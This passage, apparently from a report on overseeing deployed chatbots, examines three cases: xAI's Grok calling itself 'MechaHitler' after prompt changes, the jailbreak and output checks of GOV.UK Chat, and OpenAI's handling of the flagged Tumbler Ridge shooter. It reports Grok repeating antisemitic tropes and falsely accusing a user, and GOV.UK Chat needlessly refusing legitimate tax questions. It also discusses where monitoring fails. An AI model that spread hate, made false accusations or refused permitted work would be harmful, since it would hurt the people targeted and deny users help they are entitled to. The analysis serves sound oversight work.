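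| Wednesday 9 | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
| Saturday 12 | xAI publishes its explanation |

During those 16 hours Grok praised itself as "MechaHitler", a video-game villain, and repeated antisemitic tropes.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok later described its use of the name as satire. In another thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account seemed unrelated to the woman. Deleting a post like this does not undo the accusation for the person accused.

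To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked whether Grok's behaviour changed (ablation). It singled out three passages, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect "the tone, context and language of the post" it was answering. The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever a user had already written in the thread, including hate speech.

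None of the three instructions would alarm a reviewer much. A brand manager could ask a chatbot to match the customer's tone and be engaging, and in most threads it would do no serious harm. The harm came from combining the instructions with hateful posts, so a reviewer would have had to test them on such posts to see it. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company about its testing before release and requested answers by 11 August.

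Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it "very credulous" to blame the prompt. He argued that other companies' models do not start producing Nazi content after a small change of wording, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in the model itself. His objection is compatible with xAI's explanation, because ablations can show that Grok would not have behaved this way without those lines, but not that a better-trained model would have done the same with them. Musk's own remark about compliance also suggests that the model was part of the problem.

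xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also had a working stop button, which Article 14 would require only if Grok were a high-risk system, and even then without a deadline for pressing it. If "morning" in xAI's account means Pacific time, at least three hours passed between the first observation and the shutdown. The shutdown was also partial: KEYT reports that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab.

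A few days later xAI changed the prompt again to fix two more faults. Its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had written. By 15 July xAI had added lines telling the model to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. It later had to add the words "even when asked" to the second instruction. Developers usually maintain prompts this way, adding an instruction when a fault appears and amending it when it proves incomplete.

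### The three promises in 2026

Publishing Grok's system prompts failed as a remedy the first time it was tested. On 10 July 2025 Willison looked through the published prompt for the cause of Grok's behavior and picked the "politically incorrect" line. Two days later xAI blamed passages that had never appeared in the published versions. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to publish new prompts automatically.

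The repository still existed in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June, gives December 2025 as its last update. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI left its prompts unchanged for those five months or stopped copying the changes to the repository. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, which fits the institute's account only if xAI's repository is considered dormant. Even so, xAI had disclosed more than the seven companies in the index that publish no prompts. It has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which companies include the system prompt in their report on a model, though such a report would not reveal an overnight edit.

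**Review of changes.** No public evidence shows that the extra checks exist. xAI's framework, updated in December 2025, lists system prompts among its safeguards and describes reviews before deployment, but does not mention approval of prompt edits. The July failure came through a code update, so a check that covered only edits to the prompt file could have missed it.

In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an anonymous former employee says that the company let its safety team go and kept little safety review beyond basic filters. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he was fired in September 2025, before he was due to present on safety to xAI's leadership. These are one side's claims, though the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

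**Round-the-clock monitoring.** xAI's framework describes real-time monitoring, automatic alerts and attention to public comments on X, but it does not mention the day-and-night monitoring team that xAI promised. Two months after that promise, an update made at 11 p.m. stayed live until the following afternoon, which suggests that the team either was not in place or could not stop the Grok account quickly. In March 2026, X was again urgently investigating racist replies, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

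So by mid-2026 xAI had kept the first promise in part, and the public had no way of confirming the other two.

### How well models obey

In May, Grok followed a bad instruction. An operator with good instructions worries instead that the model won't follow them, and several experiments measure how justified that worry is.

One danger is putting too many rules in a system prompt. A model that follows each of ten unrelated rules in 95% of its answers will follow all ten in only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰). *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that adding rules can also sharply reduce compliance with a rule the model otherwise follows. In one test, models wrote Python programs that had to work and follow style rules. When a limit on line length was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. With five more rules, compliance with the line-length limit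 fell to 20% and 2%, respectively.

Both models are old by now, and a line-length limit is an awkward case because other style rules may make lines longer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) raises this objection to the whole line of research, because adding instructions usually also makes the task harder, so their number may not be the only cause of failures. But it agrees that models still drop individual requirements as the list grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword. The strongest models held steady up to a point and then got worse quickly, so an operator who adds one sentence after every complaint could see no ill effect for months.

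A separate problem is that the operator's instructions can conflict with the user's, even when neither has bad intentions. For example, an operator might ask for concise emails when a user wants a detailed project update. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on such conflicts. The models complied with a single constraint in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases when there was no conflict. When instructions conflicted, the models did not reliably prioritise the one in the system prompt. This result held for simple and elaborate instructions and for three ways of separating the operator's text from the user's, including one that emphasised the separation.

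*IHEval* (2025) tested adding a paragraph that told the model to put the system message above everything else, and found no noticeable improvement. In two-turn conversations, the average score across models ranged from 84.2% to 17.7%, depending on which parts of the conversation conflicted with the main instruction. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 28.6% in the worst arrangement. Developers have since trained newer models on the instruction hierarchy, so these scores should not be read as current. The finding about the added paragraph is more durable, because it suggests that priority has to come from training, which most operators do not control.

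Long conversations also weaken instructions. A review of earlier work in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. The suspected reason is that the model gives the fixed-length system prompt less weight as the conversation grows. The extent of the drift is disputed. In the experiments of *Drift No More?* (2025), it levelled off, and brief reminders of the goal reduced it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) likewise found that adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. It also distinguishes a model's ability to repeat its constraints from its tendency to respect them, so an operator who asks a bot to recite its rules isn't testing whether it follows them.

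### What a prompt covers

A system prompt reaches every conversation, so the first factor in the coverage formula is 100%, but the second is zero because a prompt does not recognise faults. It can make faults rarer, which may well be worth more than catching a few afterwards, but it does not alert the operator to those that still occur. A bot that holds 100,000 conversations a day and follows a rule in 99% of them breaks it in 1,000 conversations a day.

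In Grok's case, the public provided the missing detection, because strangers could read the replies on X and journalists could collect them. xAI points out that most AI use is private, which limits how much outsiders can report. If the housing office's bot had started inserting a political claim into its answers, each tenant would have seen only one odd reply, with no way of knowing that everyone else was getting the same.

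A system prompt is useful because it reaches every user at once, but so does any mistake in it. Operators can limit this risk by releasing a prompt edit to a small group first, as the Microsoft teams did with new versions of their products. If xAI had applied the July update to 1% of replies and taken the same 16 hours to stop it, the other 99% would have been generated under the old instructions. Urgent fixes would still need a faster route, with a second person available at any hour to approve the change.

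## Limits on topics: GOV.UK Chat

An operator who cannot be sure a model will follow instructions can at least limit the questions it answers. Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, has done this with GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other dealings with the state. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and its answers are supposed to come only from guidance on GOV.UK.

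The assistant became available in the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, before its official launch on 14 May. By the launch, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week, so use of the assistant could still grow much further (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

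### From question to answer

Suppose a user types, "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" Two official accounts describe what happens next: the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the government's transparency record for the tool, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the Government Digital Service belongs.)

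1. A simple pattern search looks for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model judges whether the question is a "jailbreak", an attempt to trick the assistant into an inappropriate answer.
3. The model sorts the question by what the user wants. A greeting, a request for advice and a question that GOV.UK can answer each lead to a different kind of response. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the user to clarify it. If it is out of scope, the assistant declines and tries to offer another way forward.
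4. For a question within scope, the system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. It matches by meaning, so a question about a new baby can find a page on maternity pay. It then moves current and relevant documents up the ranking.
5. The model writes an answer from the passages it has received. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
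6. A further call to a language model checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules.
7. The user sees the answer, with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check in step 6 excludes content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The model returns the numbers of any rules that the answer broke, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

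The topic limit therefore works through the choice of pages, the sorting of questions and the final check. The choice of pages is the bluntest. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, publishes detailed manuals on how it interprets tax law, but the assistant does not use them. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, a guide for tax advisers, says the assistant is unlikely to be useful beyond basic questions for that reason. Even this limit depends partly on an instruction telling Claude to ignore what it learned in training and use only the passages supplied, which a model can fail to follow.

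The design note *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the developers added the final check because colleagues who deliberately attacked the system during testing in 2024 produced problematic answers that the team did not believe it could prevent by rewriting the prompt. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive, and chose a single call for all of them. It worried most about false positives, which would block good answers, and accepted that the check would miss some inappropriate ones because this was a closed pilot.

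That excuse does not apply to a public launch. The team has since developed the checks with lawyers, content designers and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. But the team's technical account gives no current rate for either kind of error.

Checking a finished answer also takes time. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users waited 10.7 seconds on average for an answer, and that satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster ones. Streaming, which shows the text as the model writes it, would let users start reading sooner, but they could read the first sentence before the whole answer had been checked. An operator can monitor an answer as it is written and cut it off, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6. That works better for harmful content than for misleading guidance, because a statement about a benefit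 may be seriously misleading unless the next sentence gives the exception. The Government Digital Service expects streaming to require a substantial redesign of its checks. Until then, the delay allows the whole answer to be checked before the user sees any of it.

### What 90% accuracy means

The assistant went through two public pilots before launch, with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions between them.

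| | Web pilot (from late 2024) | App pilot (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests, 15 people keeping diaries for a week | Speed study with 144 people, 12 people observed |

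GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts assess the answers together with automated tools, including language models that grade qualities such as factual precision and completeness. The developers also keep a set of questions with ideal answers for comparison.

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that fail are incomplete because they address only some aspects of the question, so a failure rate of one in ten does not mean that the assistant makes something up in one answer out of ten.

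The Government Digital Service does not say which answers the 90% figure covers or how much of the scoring people did. The 1,084 hand-scored pairs come from the web pilot and represent about 4.5% of the questions asked there. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that, at its start, the trial was open to up to 15,000 business users and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The launched assistant uses a different model and is open to anyone with the app, so the 1,084 scores alone cannot establish its accuracy.

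Accuracy also leaves out unanswered questions. The assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The two rates should be read together because an operator could raise accuracy by making the assistant decline more of the difficult questions.

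Two other results from the pilots need some care. The figure of 73% of users who found the assistant useful appears to come from the 45 survey responses in the app pilot, which would mean 33 people. With so few responses, the margin of error runs from about 59% to 84%, even if the people who answered were typical of those who didn't. The assistant also withstood all 508 recorded jailbreak attempts, which is encouraging, but the published account does not explain how the team counted them. If the count came mainly from the jailbreak check, it would leave out any attempt the check missed. DSIT accepts in its record that no test can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

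How much a 10% error rate matters to users depends on what the answers get wrong. Leaving out a link to a form is a nuisance, but leaving out an income limit could lead someone to claim money she later has to repay, or not to learn of a tax bill until the penalty arrives. The accuracy score counts each of these as one inaccurate answer.

The number of inaccurate answers also grows with use. If all 15,000 questions before the official launch had received answers and a tenth of those were inaccurate, that would be 1,500 inaccurate answers in seven weeks, or about 30 a day. DSIT hopes for much heavier use. Trendall reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that up to half of these concern queries the assistant could handle. If the assistant handled 50,000 of these calls a day, with one question each, the same rate would produce 5,000 inaccurate answers a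 day. The errors would also be unevenly spread, because people in similar situations ask similar questions and may all receive the same mistake.

### Wrong answers on permitted topics

A topic limit can block a question the assistant should answer, which is a false positive. It can also let a wrong answer through because the topic is allowed, which is a false negative if the operator relies on the limit to keep answers safe.

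Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which explains tax to people on low incomes. The group found several answers that were on topic but wrong. When testers asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, the assistant said it would not. In fact, the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money. A limit on topics could not have caught this error, because the question and answer were both about tax and neither was offensive or malicious.

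Another tester asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people. The assistant said they wouldn't. That could be true, but it depends on the person's total taxable income, which may also include rent or savings interest. The answer went on to suggest checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but in *New GOV.UK chatbot*, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

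This case also shows a weakness in clarifying questions. The user's question about the pension is clear, but it leaves out a fact she doesn't know she needs to give. The assistant has to know the rule well enough to notice that the fact is missing. A helpline adviser might have asked, "Do you have any other income?"

The same thing may have happened with an answer that The Times reported at the launch. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's essay, says that someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. There is a limit for adjusted net income above £100,000. The conclusion might have been correct for a person who ended up at exactly £100,000, but the explanation would not have warned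 them that another pay rise could end their eligibility.

These examples do not disprove the official accuracy figure. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found reliability below 90% on tax questions, but it stresses that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It also found good answers. For example, when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest means a person has to file a tax return, the assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other factors might still require a return and explained how else HMRC could collect the tax.

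### Refusing questions it should answer

False positives appeared as early as the first pilot, in 2023. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the system sometimes could not answer because the relevant GOV.UK page was too long for it to process. To deal with this, the developers split pages into passages. In the web pilot that began in 2024, some users phrased questions about permitted topics in ways that the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some of them received no answer. The team therefore introduced clarifying questions.

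The launched product still refuses some questions. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked the assistant how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. It replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, it replied instead that the response had not met its content guidelines, because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice. The assistant had evidently generated an answer this time, which the final check then blocked.

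Whether the refusals were errors depends on where one draws the line between advice and information. They were correct under the government's rule that the assistant should not plan anybody's estate. But GOV.UK has pages about gifts and exemptions from inheritance tax, and a summary of them would have been a legitimate answer to much the same question. Step 5 provides for partial answers in such cases, so the assistant can explain the general rules and leave the personal decision to the user.

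A missing answer is also easier to notice than a wrong one. Flanagan knew at once that she had not received an answer and could try again, search the website or call a helpline. The person who gave a house to her sister would have no reason to do any of this, because a wrong answer would look right to her. It might well raise the satisfaction score.

That is a reason to lean towards refusal, but refusal also has drawbacks. A user who gets no answer may turn to a general chatbot, which has no such limits on its sources. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general models on more than 22,000 artificially generated questions about public services and raised concerns about whether people could trust the answers. The Government Digital Service reports that its own assistant scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. If so, each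 needless refusal may push a user towards a less accurate source.

### "Human review" by the user

British government bodies publish transparency records about their algorithmic tools in a standard format that includes an entry headed "Human review". In this entry for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT says that users will see which GOV.UK pages informed the answer and that the assistant encourages them to check those pages. The entry does not mention staff. Under "Appeals and review", DSIT adds that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance.

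DSIT published the record in October 2025 for a four-week test with up to 2,000 users. In June 2026, after the launch, the record still described that test. But its account of human review also fits the launched product, in which an answer goes straight from the automated check to the user.

The links let a careful reader see whether the assistant has distorted a page, and users in the pilots said they appreciated them. But a user who asked because she did not know the rule is poorly placed to check the answer, and the links lead only to the pages that the system used. If the search missed the page with the exception, checking the links may not reveal it. The product is also meant to save people from reading through the guidance, and a user who checks every answer properly loses much of the time she saved.

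Users may not see a need to check the answers. In the first pilot, some dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) summarises later research, in which some people believed that answers could only be wrong if they had asked badly, that information from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. The designers responded with a series of timed messages explaining why AI systems produce false statements, followed by a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After the team had improved this warning over several rounds of testing, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information, which left about one in five who did not.

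The app now uses a shorter introduction. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens, one on the assistant's purpose, one on mistakes and checking, and one on the use of data. It gives no new figure for how many people understand the warning. It also reports that users found the assistant more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, which could make them less inclined to check its answers.

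People at the Government Digital Service do more than the record describes. Staff can check answer quality and signs of misuse in an administration system. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, the servers keep conversations for 12 months, even if users clear their history. Automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for human review, and content designers and specialists from several departments have scored samples of answers. In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the government assesses the assistant through "structured user testing and independent evaluation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

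The experts who score answers recognise faults much better than users do, because they know the rules. But they check far fewer answers, and their scoring comes too late to help the person who asked. Neither the transparency record nor the privacy notice describes a procedure for telling users that an earlier answer was wrong. The scoring improves the next version of the assistant, and the rise from 76% to 90% suggests that it does this well. The user's own check is the only human check that can prevent harm from the answer on her screen. The EU AI Act does not bind this British service, but for a high-risk system in the EU, Article 26 would require trained and competent overseers rather than relying on whoever asks the question.

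Continued scoring after launch matters because results from a pilot may not last. The Government Digital Service reported in May that performance since the soft launch had stayed at the level of the app pilot, but it did not say how many live answers people had read to check this. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* examines a less reassuring example, a Home Office tool that summarises asylum cases. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of its summaries between April and July, and found a higher error rate than in the pilot.

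### A support bot with staff-written procedures

A company with a narrower subject can go further and have people write the answers in advance. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support chatbot at a software company. The first prototype worked much like GOV.UK Chat. It searched the company's manuals and had a language model write an answer. Its answers often differed from how support staff actually solved problems, so the manuals were evidently an incomplete guide to the work.

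The engineers rebuilt the bot around human-written troubleshooting procedures. When a customer reports a fault, the new version classifies the message, looks for the closest known topic and asks for clarification if several topics fit. A language model then extracts the details the procedure needs, such as the product concerned. The software selects the matching steps and puts them into a standard format, so the model no longer has to work out the solution.

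Support staff maintain this knowledge through a web page, where they can update topics, specify which details the bot must collect, log queries it could not resolve and track gaps in its coverage. If the bot refuses questions about a new error message, for example, staff can write the missing procedure so that it can answer the next customer who asks.

GOV.UK Chat can't easily adopt staff-written procedures, which suit a product with perhaps a few hundred recurring problems. Its developers rule out fixes for individual questions because the assistant covers so many pages that every improvement has to work across all of them. Staff-written procedures also need upkeep, since one that was correct last year may be wrong after a software update.

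A log of unresolved queries also misses some errors, because it collects cases in which the bot failed to find an answer. If the bot confidently selects the wrong procedure, the query may never enter the log unless the customer comes back to complain. The log is therefore useful for finding needless refusals but a poor way to find wrong answers on permitted topics.

How well the redesigned bot works is unknown. Suksakul and colleagues studied how people organised its development, using diaries by two of the engineers who built it and interviews with eight AI specialists, each with at least three years' experience. The engineers reviewed each other's entries, and a researcher outside the daily work checked them against project records. The team then sorted the material into themes such as authority and collaboration. This is a reasonable way to find out who made decisions and why plans changed,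 but the two engineers may well judge their own project kindly. The diaries end with an internal trial and preparations for deployment. The engineers tracked how accurately the bot classified queries, but the paper includes none of the results, so there is no error rate to compare with GOV.UK Chat's 10%.

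## Staff review of flagged conversations: ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Limits on the topics a chatbot will discuss do little about a dangerous user, because someone planning an attack may carry it out even if the chatbot refuses to answer. OpenAI therefore uses software to search ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence, and staff read what the software flags. In June 2025 this process identified a user from British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people, six of them at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

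### From a flag to the police

The first step is automatic. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI can use blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Nobody can compile a similar list for threats, because a sentence like "I want them all dead by Friday" might come from someone planning a shooting, a novelist or someone stuck on a level of a video game. The classifier has to estimate which from the rest of the conversation.

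According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the system detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others, a "small team" trained on the company's usage policies reads the conversation and is authorized to act, including by banning the account. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the reviewers of the Tumbler Ridge account had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies, which can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban, and whether to refer the case to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

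A referral to police needs a stricter test than a ban because a mistaken referral may send armed officers to the home of someone who wrote a short story, whereas a mistaken ban only takes away a user's access to a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI's test for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

### June 2025 to April 2026

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees then discussed the messages. Some of them saw signs of possible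 real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

These press reports describe the messages only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether the scenes of gun violence were fiction or rehearsal for an attack, or how close the decision was. But people inside the company argued about the case, which suggests that it was not an obvious false positive.

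On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, after learning of the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account and reported that to the police too. O'Leary writes that OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it had not caught her.

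Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before over her mental health, so they would have had some context for a report from OpenAI. She had also allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. Even so, officers would have needed grounds to act on the report, and any action they took would have had to remain effective for the eight months until the shooting.

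David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the attack. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, also reports that the family of a badly injured girl has sued the company for negligence.

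### The old and new tests for a referral

In a letter dated 26 February 2026, two days after four Canadian ministers met OpenAI, O'Leary writes that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account. A reviewer checking for a plan will look for a target, a means and a time, and could miss a dangerous person who doesn't type all three into a chatbot.

According to O'Leary, the newer criteria are more flexible because there may be a potential risk of imminent violence even if a user never discusses the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

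In a hypothetical case, a man writes for a week about hating his old school and asks how long the police take to reach a remote town, but he mentions no weapon or date. A reviewer could reasonably find no imminent plan under the old test. The new test allows the reviewer to ask an expert what the pattern suggests and refer the man despite the missing details.

O'Leary states that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. This means OpenAI already had enough information, and its criteria at the time prevented a referral. However, the company made this judgment after it knew the outcome. A fairer test of the new criteria would give reviewers this account mixed in with similar ones, without telling them which user went on to kill, and count how many of the others they also referred.

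The new criteria still include the word "imminent", which fits this case badly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the managers who saw no imminent violence in June may have been literally right. Imminence is a sensible condition for sending a patrol car, but it works less well for deciding whether to tell the police about someone whose danger may build up over months.

OpenAI probably began loosening the criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dates its work with outside experts to "several months ago". If so, it could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had banned for violence under the old ones. O'Leary does not mention such a review. It would have been a much smaller job than searching live traffic, because the software had already found those accounts and staff had read them.

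She did make several other commitments:

- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a referral reaches the right people quickly.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.
- ChatGPT would direct distressed users to helplines in their own country or region.

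OpenAI gave the first public count of its referrals to law enforcement in a post on 30 October 2026, reporting more than 200 in the third quarter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The post gave no breakdown. It also gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether 200 is a rise (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027. To help readers judge the referral criteria, those reports would have to include how many cases staff considered but did not refer, and what the police found when they followed up the cases that were referred.

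In the same post, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. These measures may make ChatGPT less useful to an attacker, but they don't lead anyone to contact the attacker.

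### Failing to detect and failing to act

OpenAI failed to act on the first account. Its classifier flagged the conversations, several employees recognised the danger, and there turned out to be plenty of time to act, so a better classifier would not have helped. In the coverage formula, the first three shares were adequate and the last was zero, at least if the action that counts is a call to the police.

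OpenAI admitted that it failed to recognise the second account as belonging to a user it had banned. It made the connection only after Van Rootselaar's name was in the news. O'Leary does not describe what Van Rootselaar wrote on the second account, so it is unclear whether the conversations themselves should have triggered a flag.

The ban may have contributed to this. It stopped Van Rootselaar from using an account that OpenAI had identified as dangerous, but it also meant the company could no longer monitor her chats there. A banned user who opens a new account starts with a clean record, and a classifier that relies on a pattern across many chats has to start over. Keeping the old account open and monitoring it closely would have preserved the evidence, but OpenAI would have continued serving someone whom staff suspected of planning violence. An operator that bans such a user without telling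 anyone loses this information without removing the danger.

OpenAI has also missed harm because it was not looking for it. While some users were losing touch with reality in long conversations with ChatGPT, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

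The EU AI Act did not apply to the Canadian case, and its high-risk rules normally don't cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Article 26 is still a useful comparison because it requires overseers to have authority as well as competence. OpenAI's reviewers had the authority to ban users, but according to the Wall Street Journal, the employees who wanted to call the police needed to persuade senior managers and were unable to.

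Requiring a manager's approval protects innocent users from a single overzealous reviewer, but it can also block a justified referral to the police. An operator needs some way to find out how often that happens. For example, an outside panel could reread a sample of the cases in which staff recommended a referral and managers refused. Article 14 would not require this even for a high-risk system, because it gives people power over what the system produces, and reporting a user to the police is a separate matter.

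### Why flags swamp reviewers

This worked example shows the drawbacks of having the software flag more conversations, a natural thing to want after Tumbler Ridge. Every number in it is invented except the number of users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and OpenAI was claiming more than 1 billion by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so 900 million is a reasonable figure for the months in between.

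Assume that in a given week one user in 100,000 is a real danger to somebody, and that the classifier flags 90% of these users and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else.

1. The number of dangerous users is 900,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 9,000.
2. The classifier flags 90% of them, which is 8,100, and misses 900.
3. It also flags 0.1% of the other 899,991,000 users, which is about 900,000 people.
4. Staff therefore have about 908,000 flags to read. At five minutes each, that takes roughly 75,700 hours a week, or about 1,900 people working 40 hours each.

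Even if a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, reviewers would read an average of 111 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, because harmless users are so much more numerous. Anyone doing that all week will get used to clicking "no action" and might dismiss a dangerous conversation out of habit.

The obvious remedy is to raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the highest-scoring conversations. The table adds two higher thresholds with invented error rates.

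| Share flagged (dangerous / harmless users) | Dangerous users flagged | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users flagged | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 0.1% | 8,100 | 900 | 900,000 | 1,900 |
| 60% / 0.01% | 5,400 | 3,600 | 90,000 | 200 |
| 30% / 0.001% | 2,700 | 6,300 | 9,000 | 24 |

The setting in the second row needs about 1,700 fewer staff than the looser setting in the first, and staff read the conversations of 810,000 fewer harmless people every week. But it misses 2,700 dangerous users whom the looser setting would have found.

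The test for referring users to the police then excludes more of the dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers at the loosest setting recognise all 8,100 dangerous users but may refer only those who have named a target, a means and a time. If one in ten has done so, OpenAI refers 810 to the police and does not report the other 7,290 it knows about. Van Rootselaar's first account would be among the 7,290.

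A looser test produces too many false reports instead. If reviewers refer all 8,100 but also misjudge 1% of the harmless users in their queue, the police receive 9,000 false reports a week, more than the true ones. Officers who learn that most of these reports are false will probably start treating them as low priority.

OpenAI's actual volume is far lower than this. It made more than 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week, from more than a billion weekly users. Dangerous users may be much rarer than one in 100,000, OpenAI may flag far fewer people, or it may drop nearly all flagged cases before a referral. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without figures for the earlier steps.

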